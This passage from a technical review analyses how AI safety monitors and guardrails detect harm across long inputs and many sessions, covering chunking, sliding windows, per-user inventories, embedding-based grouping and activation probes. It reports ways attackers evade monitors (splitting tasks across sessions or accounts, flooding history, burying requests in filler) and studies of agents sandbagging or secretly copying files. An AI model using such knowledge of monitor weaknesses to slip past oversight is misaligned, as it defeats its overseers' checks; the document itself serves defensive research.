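A specific rule also misses harm outside what it checks. Xu tested cases where the leak might appear in the requested field or in a detail mentioned in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but 1.4% of those elsewhere. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless sessions, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. A ledger should have the same weakness. If it records only payees and amounts, the judge will have no record that the agent also deleted the audit log.

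The right procedure may also differ from one kind of harm to another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. A second run with the opposite opinion and a comparison rule gave an average of 83.9%, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini had scored in the high nineties on leaked data and was at chance here. (These are results from a corrected benchmark, after Xu found a bias in the original.)

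### Harm spread over many sessions

Most operators can't rerun every request under different conditions, but they have many sessions from the same users, and combining these can reveal harm that no single session shows. In the invented example above, "several attempts" appears in 10% of harmless runs and 50% of harmful ones. Suppose a monitor sees five independent sessions from the same user, either all harmless or all harmful, and flags the user if at least two contain several attempts. It would catch 81% of harmful users and wrongly flag 8% of harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87%, compared with 70% from a single session.

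An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that look innocent, so that each session reveals less. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reports that splitting tasks this way reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. General models acting as monitors could still tell harmful from harmless intentions with up to 86% accuracy on a set of 50 tasks. The difficulty is gathering the right steps before the monitor judges them.

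The simplest approach is to join all the sessions into one long log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared this with judging each session separately and with selecting up to 50 of the most unusual messages for the monitor to read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the monitor in all three approaches. The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, most spread over 20 to 40 sessions. A second version of the attacks had reworded sessions that looked more like authorised work.

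| What the monitor read | Attacks flagged | Reworded attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

In the original attacks, at least one session always looked harmful by itself, so the monitor didn't need to connect sessions to catch them. The reworded attacks are a better test. In 12 of them, the monitor found nothing wrong with any single session, but it caught five of those 12 when it read the whole log. Reading sessions together can also hide evidence. In six other reworded attacks, the monitor flagged a session when it read that session alone but missed the attack when it read the whole log.

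The logs averaged about 42,000 tokens and the longest had about 133,000, far below the model's limit of a million. Azarafrooz concludes that the harmless material kept the monitor from detecting the attack. That fits the dilution account, but the wording of the sessions must also have mattered, because the whole-log monitor caught 23 attacks before the sessions were reworded and 13 afterward.

The advantage of selecting messages is harder to interpret. Each attack has between 22 and 40 messages, according to the published counts, so all of them would fit in a buffer of 50. If those counts are complete, the selection may have left out very little, and the benefit might come from the order of the messages, from merging similar ones or from the different instructions this monitor received. Azarafrooz also warns that the samples are too small to measure most of these differences reliably. The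 attacks are synthetic, and all the monitors are Claude models.

### Keeping an inventory

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, avoid a long log by keeping an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires. A language model then reads the AI's output from each session and records which of these components it contains. The inventory combines the records:

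V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here vⱼ is a row of zeros and ones for session j, with a 1 for each component that appeared. The inventory V has a 1 for every component that has appeared in any session. If an attack has four components and a user obtained two in one session and a third a month later, the inventory contains three of the four. The system flags the user when the share of components obtained reaches a threshold. Harmless sessions leave the inventory unchanged, so they can't dilute it the way filler dilutes attention.

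Isak and Dressman compared three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 cases. Judging sessions separately gave 44.6% recall with 96.2% precision. Reading the 20 messages most similar to known attack components gave 72.0% recall, and using the inventory gave 75.0%. Considering sessions together raised recall substantially, but the inventory did only slightly better than the selected messages. The published rates are consistent with a set of 168 attacks, and in a set of that size the inventory would have caught five more.

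When an attacker flooded the history with copies of one harmful session, recall fell less for the inventory than for the selected messages. With 25 copies, it fell from 73% to 66% for the inventory and from 59% to 43% for the selected messages. Recall rose and fell irregularly at the numbers of copies in between, and these results come from only 100 attacks. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any detector, although the introduction to *Magnet* describes the selected-message detector as vulnerable to that too.

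An inventory has to be specific to be useful, so it shares the ledger's main weakness and can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed. It also keeps every entry, so a programmer who uses an AI every day for years might innocently collect most of the components on a list. An operator could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for that to happen before collecting more components.

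### Linking different accounts

Keeping a record for each user does little to catch someone who uses several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups sessions by content instead. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and places it in the group with the most similar average embedding. If no group is close enough, it starts a new one. When a group has several moderately suspicious sessions, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious sessions together and decides whether they form an attack.

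This is a cascade that works across users. Most requests go through only the first monitor and a quick comparison with the groups, so the added delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the system refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
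|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped sessions | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped sessions | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the grouped monitor could also reach 85.0% recall at a false positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the ordinary monitor.

Grouping clearly helps, but even at the lower false positive rate of 1.47%, the system would refuse many harmless conversations. In one simulated attack, with 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, it would refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. Real attacks probably make up much less than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of grouping shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

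In a separate exercise in which people tried to get past the system, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose only over the first few thousand tokens. Participants often reused variants of the same attack, which made their sessions easier to link. A more careful attacker might leave fewer similarities.

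Monitors can also link separate pieces of work by comparing changes in a shared project. Xu cites Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who studied agents that spread an attack over many changes to the same code. Monitors that simply read more of the history were still easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

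Some patterns appear only when transcripts are compared. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions at a time, run every one to three days. One check looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer could earn that score without solving the task. Each of those sessions might look like an ordinary mediocre attempt, but counting the scores is enough to find the cluster. The developers confirmed every finding in the original logs before acting on it.

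## Does splitting a long input into pieces restore detection?

Joining sessions into one log can reveal harm that no single session shows, but it also surrounds the evidence with more filler. With chunking, the operator instead cuts a long input into pieces, the monitor judges each piece separately, and the system flags the whole input if the monitor flags any piece. A short needle makes up a much larger share of its piece than of the whole input, as long as no cut goes through it.

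If dilution causes most misses, splitting the input into chunks should restore most of the lost detection. It did in the Wikipedia test, but it also produced many more false alarms. Chunking works poorly for harm that shows only when the monitor connects events far apart in the input.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f. It passes the piece with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it passes all N pieces of a harmless input with probability (1 − f)^N, so

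false positive rate for the whole input = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at 1%, the monitor would flag 8% of harmless inputs that have eight pieces and 47% of those that have 64. To keep the total at a chosen rate F, the operator needs

f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/N)

which is close to F/N when F is small. For a total of 1% with 64 pieces, f has to be about 0.016%, or one harmless piece in 6,400. The operator can get there by raising the threshold for each piece, but the monitor will then miss some needles that it would have caught.

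How much harmful content a monitor misses at a higher threshold depends on how well it separates harmful pieces from harmless ones. DeFuse, the detector of planted instructions, still scored long documents that contained them above clean ones almost every time, so a higher threshold for long documents would have reduced its recall very little. A monitor that gives similar scores to implicit harm and ordinary text would lose much more recall.

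Real errors aren't independent. A monitor that is oversensitive to medical content might flag half the pieces of a medical textbook and none of a cookbook. If all pieces of an input always received the same verdict, the rate for whole inputs would stay at f regardless of the number of pieces. The formula therefore shows that splitting can raise the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much.

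False alarms also make recall look better. Let r be the probability that the monitor flags the piece with the needle. The system flags the input unless the monitor passes that piece and all the others:

recall = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − f)^(N − 1)

If the monitor flags the piece containing the needle 70% of the time (r) and each harmless piece 1% of the time (f), recall on an input split into 64 pieces is 84%. The extra 14 points come from inputs where the monitor missed the needle but flagged a harmless piece. If a flag blocks the whole input, the needle is still blocked. But a reviewer who receives only the flagged piece will see nothing wrong with it and may dismiss the case.

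### Chunking in the Wikipedia test

Chen and colleagues tested chunking on the six guardrails whose attention they had analysed, splitting each input into non-overlapping pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. The table compares the two larger sizes with reading the whole input at once. F1 combines precision and recall, and all figures are means for the six guardrails. The false positive rates for whole inputs are averages of the published results for each guardrail.

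| Words in input | F1, whole | F1, 256-word pieces | F1, 512-word pieces | False positives, whole | False positives, 256-word pieces | False positives, 512-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 14.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 16.3% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 18.6% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 17.0% | 39.1% | 29.7% |
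| 32,768 | 40.2 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 15.8% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

With chunking, F1 hardly falls as the input grows. This is good evidence that the guardrails can still recognise the needles and that the surrounding text is what stops them. (At 256 words there is only one piece, so the one-point difference from an ordinary reading must come from something other than the cutting.)

The false positive rate tripled over the same range. Several guardrails had already cleared every block of the filler, so the rate might well be higher on ordinary documents. It was highest with the smallest pieces. With 64-word pieces, the guardrails flagged 75% of the harmless inputs at the longest length.

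The false positive rate doesn't rise as the formula predicts. Going from one 256-word piece to four raises it as much as if each added piece had a 2.6% chance of triggering a false alarm. Between 64 and 128 pieces, that chance is only about 0.2%. Presumably, some inputs or some guardrails account for most of the false alarms, so added pieces often trigger false alarms on inputs that already had one. Splitting the harmless needles between pieces may also have contributed to the early rise.

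False alarms on filler must also account for some of the recovered recall. If the piece with a harmless needle triggers a false alarm 14% of the time, as it does in 256-word inputs, then the filler alone must trigger one in about 36% of the longest inputs. It would do so equally often when the needle is unsafe. If the guardrails caught 79% of unsafe needles in the pieces containing them, about their recall on 256-word inputs, false alarms on filler would raise recall to 86%, so most of the recovery would still come from detecting the needles.

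F1 understates the importance of false alarms here because 58% of the test inputs are unsafe. If 10 of 1,000 inputs of the longest length were unsafe, the rates in the table imply that an ordinary reading would wrongly flag about 156 of the 990 safe ones. Splitting the inputs into 512-word pieces would raise that to about 346, and 256-word pieces to about 449. The 256-word pieces score half a point higher on F1 than the 512-word pieces, but hardly any operator would accept about 100 more false alarms for that.

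### Routing by length

The best piece size varies, so Chen and colleagues chose it based on the input's length. They divided their test into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight lengths and two types of text (prompts and responses). For each guardrail and group, they chose the piece size with the highest F1 on 70% of the needles, or no splitting if that scored better. They then tested these choices on the remaining needles and on four other test sets.

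As with attention-head sharpening, an "unsafe" verdict on the whole input is final. Otherwise the guardrail reads the pieces, if the routing table calls for it, and the system flags the input if any piece is unsafe:

final flag = flag on the whole input OR flag on any piece

This rule can add flags to those from the ordinary reading but can't remove any, so it keeps all of that reading's correct detections and false alarms. Neither recall nor the false positive rate can therefore fall, at least when all the answers are readable.

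On the Wikipedia test, mean F1 rose from 64.86 to 82.03. Safe recall fell from 83.08% to 70.60%, so the false positive rate rose from 16.92% to 29.40%. The false positive rate also rose on one set of long responses, from 26.33% to 31.53%. On another set, it fell slightly, from 24.85% to 23.73%, which should be impossible under the rule. Unreadable answers are again the likely explanation.

The mean gain over all five test sets was 21.79 points, compared with 12.56 for sharpening.

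| Guardrail | F1 on Wikipedia test, whole input | With chunking and routing | Mean gain over five sets, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.84 | 82.75 | 40.01 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 48.38 | 79.60 | 39.98 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 50.00 | 77.42 | 26.36 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.85 | 84.39 | 22.68 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 80.29 | 85.19 | 1.75 |
| PolyGuard | 80.77 | 82.83 | −0.08 |

Chunking helps most where monitors do badly on the whole input. These include the two versions of NemotronGuard, which often gave unreadable answers to long inputs. Shorter pieces probably helped them answer in the required format as well as detect the needle. Qwen3Guard-Gen gains little because it does well until inputs get very long, and the averages include many shorter ones. PolyGuard gains nothing overall because its small improvement on the Wikipedia test is offset by losses on the two sets of long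 responses. It presumably raised more false alarms on those sets, since its false positive rate on short inputs was already about a third.

Chunking raised recall on both sets of attacks, but neither set has any safe inputs, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 100% on both. On one set, all six guardrails reached 100% recall with chunking, up from an average of 73.59%. That set is also an easy test of chunking, because harmful examples fill most of each prompt and nearly every piece gives the guardrail another chance to flag it. On the other set, where harmless text surrounds a single harmful request, recall rose from 65.00% to 81.25%.

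Chunking gave similar results when the filler was something other than English Wikipedia articles. It raised mean F1 from 47.0 to 71.0 in conversations, from 67.9 to 80.0 in code, and from 57.4 to 74.1 in Chinese text. Conversations still had the lowest score.

Routing adds little beyond what a single fixed piece size achieves. The average over the five sets is 61.77 without any remedy, 82.16 with one fixed piece size and 83.56 with the full routing rule, so an operator could get about 94% of the benefit by using one size everywhere. An operator who still wants a routing table would do better to choose the sizes by recall at a tolerable false positive rate, because choosing by F1 on a set where most inputs are unsafe favours settings that flag too much.

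Chunking with routing processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. The guardrail reads the text at most twice, once whole and once in pieces, so the tokens beyond double are probably its instructions, which accompany every piece. As with sharpening, the ratio could be higher in ordinary traffic. Token counts overstate the extra computation, though, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones and so makes far fewer comparisons in short pieces. The guardrail can also process the pieces in parallel.

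### Harmful passages in news articles

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested chunking on much shorter inputs. They placed each of 94 hateful passages second in a sequence of four, with three harmless news texts of 250 to 350 words, and asked a language model to translate the full sequence. A safeguard checked the input first, either whole or in pieces of up to 300 words.

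The measured rate is how often the model produced a harmful translation. This requires the safeguard to miss the passage and the model to agree to translate it, so the rate understates the safeguard's misses. The understatement should be smallest for models that seldom refuse, so the table gives the results for Qwen3, an open model that translated most of what got past the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Passage alone | With news texts, read whole | With news texts, read in pieces |
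|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.0% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

About a thousand words of surrounding news were enough to hide most of the unsafe passages from all three versions of Llama Guard. Splitting the input into pieces helped a great deal, but the two older versions still missed many passages that they caught in isolation. One likely reason is that the cuts didn't line up with the passages, so a piece could contain only part of a passage along with some news.

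The comparison unfairly favours the Moderation API, which looks far better than the others. Chu and colleagues had used it to decide which passages were harmful enough to include, so it was certain to flag them when given each one alone. Their measure also leaves out false alarms, so it's impossible to tell how many chunking added.

### Where to cut

Overlapping the pieces deals with cuts that would split unsafe content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of small guardrail models that read prompts and use a sliding window for long inputs. In its example, the window is 1,024 tokens long and moves forward 512 tokens at a time. The guardrail judges each window separately and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe.

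With a window of W tokens and a step of s, any passage of up to W − s tokens fits entirely inside at least one window. This is because some window always starts fewer than s tokens before the passage does. In the example, no cut can split a passage of up to 512 tokens without leaving it whole in another window. An input of L tokens, if it is longer than one window, needs

N = ⌈(L − W)/s⌉ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. An input of 10,000 tokens needs four windows of 4,096 tokens with a step of 2,048, or 19 windows of 1,024 tokens with a step of 512. A step of half the window means that the guardrail reads nearly every token twice.

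The smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model has a false positive rate of 4.3% on short public tests. If that rate held for every window and errors were independent, the model would flag 16% of harmless inputs with four windows and 57% of those with 19. The true figures should be lower, because the tests contain many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and because overlapping windows share half their text. Larger windows would mean fewer chances for a false alarm, but the model was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so a 4,096-token window would bring back some of the problem that splitting is meant to solve.

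The case for the sliding window rests on this reasoning, not on measured detection rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* also claims that the method catches attacks that spread a harmful request over a long input so that each region looks safe. That is doubtful if the regions are longer than a window. Overlap helps with a passage that crosses a cut, but it can't connect two passages that never appear in the same window.

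Very small pieces also cause problems. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks a model's answer as the model writes it. The paper argues that judging one token at a time leads to frequent guardrail calls and unstable decisions, so its guardrail checks complete sentences instead. Splitting a long input at the end of a sentence, paragraph or agent message has the same advantage, because each piece is more likely to make sense.

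An operator can also require more than one suspicious piece before flagging an input. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) does this with scores from a model's activations, combining the most suspicious windows so that an isolated keyword is less likely to trigger a flag. With 64 independent pieces and a 1% false positive rate on each, requiring two flags would reduce the false positive rate for the whole input from 47% to 13%.

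Requiring several pieces to be flagged would miss an unsafe line that appears in only one piece. Overlapping windows could show the monitor that line twice, but they would also repeat any harmless sentence that misled it. The rule is better suited to harm that recurs throughout an input.

### Sandbagging in agents' transcripts

The tests so far used small guardrails and planted passages. A small experiment from a 30-hour project, published in August 2026, tried chunking with a larger prompted monitor on ag
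transcripts from the MALT dataset. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI agents, built MALT because it had no reliable labels for checking its own monitors. People reviewed the transcripts by hand. Some show bad behaviour that arose naturally, and others show bad behaviour that a prompt asked for.

The experiment used 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and sandbagged, or deliberately did worse than it could, in the other 260. The researchers first removed the message that told an agent to sandbag. GPT-4.1 mini then gave a score from 0 to 100 to either the whole transcript or each run of 20 consecutive messages. When it scored the runs separately, the highest score counted for the transcript. The threshold was 50.

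| What the agent did | Share of the whole-transcript monitor's misses that chunking recovered |
|---|---|
| Solved only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused in various ways | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | A small gain |
| Reasoned about irrelevant parts of the task | None |
| Gave up with resources left | None |

On 552 of the 553 transcripts, chunking did at least as well as reading the whole transcript. Every transcript fits easily into GPT-4.1 mini's context window of a million tokens, and OpenAI reports that the model retrieves planted facts from any position in that window, but this ability didn't carry over to recognising sandbagging.

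The researchers suggest that chunking helps when the evidence is concentrated in one stretch of the transcript. This fits the dilution account, but they didn't measure where the evidence was. In the two categories with no improvement, both monitors missed all 70 transcripts and scored nearly all of them close to zero, so filler can't be the main problem there. Reasoning about irrelevant details may not look like sandbagging in a piece of any length, and a monitor can hardly detect that an agent gave up too early without information about what the agent still had available.

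The type of behaviour affected detection at least as much as transcript length did. Both monitors caught a larger share of refusals in longer transcripts, while the chunked monitor's recall for partial solutions and for pretending to be weaker was roughly the same at all lengths. In transcripts of about 55,000 tokens, the whole-transcript monitor caught around half the refusals but almost none of the partial solutions.

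The chunked monitor raised no false alarms on the 293 normal transcripts, so the true rate for similar transcripts is probably below about 1%. This is much lower than the guardrails' false alarm rate in the Wikipedia test. Pieces of 20 messages are fairly large, so there were fewer chances for an error, and the monitor's prompt was written to detect one kind of behaviour. Its scores also tended to be near 0 or 100, so few harmless pieces scored close to the threshold.

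A fairer comparison would have tried several thresholds. Taking the highest of several scores tends to raise the result even if the monitor is no better at detecting sandbagging, so part of the gain might have come from what was in effect a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold for the whole-transcript monitor might have recovered some of the same cases. The experiment also tested only one monitor and one piece size, and nearly all the sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet being prompted to do it.

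### Evidence in different pieces

Chunking can't catch the agent that makes three smaller payments instead of one forbidden transfer if the rule and the payments all fall in different pieces. Each of the four pieces looks harmless by itself, so no threshold can fix the problem. A window long enough to contain the rule and all three payments would work, but it might also be long enough for dilution to return.

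Missing context can cause false alarms as well. A complaint to a landlord might quote a threatening message in full, and a monitor that receives only the quotation may flag it as a threat. Putting the task's instructions at the top of every piece takes little extra compute and helps prevent both missed detections and false alarms, but only if the instructions contain the missing context.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives an example from its benchmark of 104 harmful tasks. An agent copies a user's pictures into another folder, as it might when making a backup, but its instructions were to do this secretly so that the pictures could be stolen later. A monitor that saw only the command passed it, while one that also saw the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged it.

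In this benchmark the monitor judges the agent at each step, and a flag at any step counts as a detection. Monitors usually caught between 65% and 85% of the harmful tasks, and they generally did worse without the agent's reasoning. The paper takes this drop as a sign that single actions lack context. That is plausible, but the monitor also lost the user's instruction, which could explain some of the drop, since an instruction to move files "stealthily" makes the intent fairly clear.

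Summarising before judging is a way to keep more context. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method Anthropic uses to monitor models that operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction separately, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. The first step works on short texts, as chunking does, but the second can connect events that were far apart. Sumers and colleagues call this early research.

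*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* found that this method caught more harmful tasks than judging step by step, even when the step-by-step monitor could read the agent's reasoning. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure counts only harmful tasks, so the summaries may also have made harmless work look more suspicious without affecting the score.

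A summary can leave out the one line that matters, which *HaloGuard 1.0* gives as its reason for preferring overlapping windows. The ledger of facts used on the split payments had the same problem when it recorded the payments but not the rule against the transfer. The second step can also miss evidence that the summaries preserve. If the summaries preserve the evidence in 90% of harmful cases and the second step recognises it in 90% of those, recall is 81%. Having the second step check the original text behind suspicious summaries could remove some false alarms, but it would still miss evidence in text whose summary didn't look suspicious.

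## Can monitors that read a model's internal activations cope with long inputs?

An activation probe scores every token and combines the scores into one verdict on the whole input. How well it copes with long inputs depends mostly on how it combines them. When Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts, a probe that averaged the scores missed 99% of them. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3%, with a false positive rate of about 1%.

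### From token scores to a verdict

In the simplest probe, the score of token j is a weighted sum of its activations, xⱼ, with learned weights w:

sⱼ = w · xⱼ

The next step is to combine the scores, which researchers call pooling. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful request contributes 20 tokens that score +5, and every other token scores −1. If the input has 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = +0.2, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. If the input has 10,000 tokens, the mean is about −0.99 and the probe misses it. The maximum is +5 for both inputs. The table also shows a weighted average, in which a token with score s has weight exp(s), so high scores count for more.

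| Tokens in input | Mean | Weighted average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 4.94 | 5 |
| 1,000 | −0.88 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 1.68 | 5 |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.55 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold wouldn't make the mean reliable. In 10,000 tokens, the harmful request raises the mean by only 0.012, and the means of harmless documents probably differ by much more than that. The weighted average works on longer inputs, but it too falls below zero, at about 40,000 tokens. Filler similarly dilutes attention in the guardrails that Chen and colleagues studied.

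In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. Filler after a harmful request therefore can't change a probe's scores for the request itself, though filler before it can. This gives probes an advantage over those guardrails, which have to gather everything they need at the last token. A probe that reads only the last token has the same limitation as the guardrails. Probes also avoid one of the drawbacks of chunking, because the monitored model processes the whole input, so the activations at one token can reflect something from thousands of tokens earlier.

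### Why a maximum raises false alarms

Taking the maximum is like splitting the input into one-token chunks, so false alarms accumulate as they do with chunking, but with far more chances for an error. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold and tokens were independent, the maximum would exceed the threshold in 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without independence, the rate for n chances could be anything from the rate for one chance to n times that rate, which would be 90% for 900,000 tokens.

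The operator can raise the threshold for longer inputs. Suppose the harmless tokens' scores in the illustration were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the operator would need a threshold of about +3.3 for 1,000 tokens and +4.6 for a million. A request that scores +5 would exceed both thresholds, but one that scores +4 would be missed in the million-token input.

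Real scores probably include more extreme values than this, because harmless text sometimes contains alarming words. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for high-stakes conversations flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

### How the Gemini probes combine scores

Kramár and colleagues compared several kinds of pooling, each of which deals with one problem and tends to leave another. The mean is the simplest:

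score = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

It makes a stray high-scoring token almost harmless, but it dilutes a short request just as badly. A moving-average probe tries to fix this by updating an average as it moves through the text and keeping the highest value the average reaches:

Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁, score = maxⱼ Eⱼ

Later filler can't lower a peak the average has already reached. But Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the newest token half the weight. In the illustration, one stray token scoring +5 after a long run of −1s would raise the average to +2, so this probe has little protection against isolated high-scoring tokens.

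The other designs first pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which outputs a new list of numbers, yⱼ. They then use several heads, ten by default. In an attention probe, each head h has a learned query qₕ, which determines how much weight a token gets, and a learned value vₕ, which determines how harmful it appears:

score = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)]

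Enough filler will outweigh a short harmful request in a probe, as it does in a guardrail's attention. For 20 harmful tokens to keep half the weight in a 10,000-token input, their exponents must be about 6.2 higher than those of the other tokens. In a 900,000-token input, the gap must be about 10.7, and training only on short inputs doesn't require a probe to learn a gap that large.

MultiMax removes the denominator. Each head takes its single highest value, and the probe adds these together:

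score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

No amount of filler can lower this score, but any additional token can raise it. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a rolling window, which computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is

Aₜ = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ), with j from t − 9 to t

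and the head's score is the largest Aₜ. The denominator now covers only ten tokens, so text elsewhere can't dilute the average, and a stray token has to compete with its neighbours. In the illustration, a plain average over ten tokens would give a single stray +5 a score of only −0.4. An attention-weighted average offers less protection, because a head that gives the stray token most of the weight will produce a score close to +5.

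All of these probes can run as the model processes the input, without storing all of its activations. Even an attention probe needs to store only two numbers per head, the current average and the total weight so far, which it can update with each new token.

### Short training inputs, long test inputs

The probes monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from halfway through its layers. Kramár and colleagues list a training set of only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that became malicious over several turns. For each probe design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They set the thresholds using the same validation data, which contained no long inputs.

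The harmless test prompts were the padded coding questions described earlier, which average more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last code collection. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
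|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Rolling window | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.37 | 55.41 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 |
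| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01 | 13.42 | 0.2 |

The mean and attention probes work reasonably well on short attacks and miss nearly all the long ones, as dilution predicts. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but in their results it flagged none of the long harmless prompts.

The designs based on a maximum raise too many false alarms instead. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Each head adds a maximum that tends to rise with length, so more heads can mean more false alarms.

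This may be largely because Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on short inputs. They also report results that give missed attacks less weight, which favours thresholds that flag fewer prompts. With that weighting, the same design flagged 23.40% of the harmless prompts and missed only 0.87% of the attacks. The moving average's false positive rate fell from 13.55% to 4.19%, while its misses rose from 1.73% to 4.76%. The comparison is imperfect because the new weighting may also have changed which of the 100 copies they kept. The results still suggest that these probes separate harmful from harmless prompts better than the table implies, and that an operator should set the threshold on inputs as long as the ones the probe will read.

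The rolling window has the best balance of the probes trained on short inputs. The published percentages for these probes are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling window would have missed seven and the mean would have missed 229. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The better designs differ by only a few prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their best ones.

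Surprisingly, the rolling window missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. Filler can trigger a flag by accident, but at a false positive rate of 1.23% this can explain only about one percentage point of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better on the long attacks. The two sets contain different requests, so those in the long set may be easier to recognise.

Among the prompted models, Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%, although both had done about equally well on short ones. Pro missed more than Flash on both long and short inputs, so its errors probably have more to do with a cautious threshold than with length. Their prompts covered one specific kind of misuse, which makes the search easier than checking for a long list of forbidden categories.

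Over all nine test sets, Flash had the lowest weighted error, at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21%. The rolling-window probe had an error of 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues claim that one variant of the probe outperforms all the language models, but its error in their table is 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's. The published totals also fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash would still be ahead, with an error of about 3.1% compared with about 4.2% for the rolling-window probe. The probe also missed 42% of the short adaptive attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

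### The cost of training on long inputs

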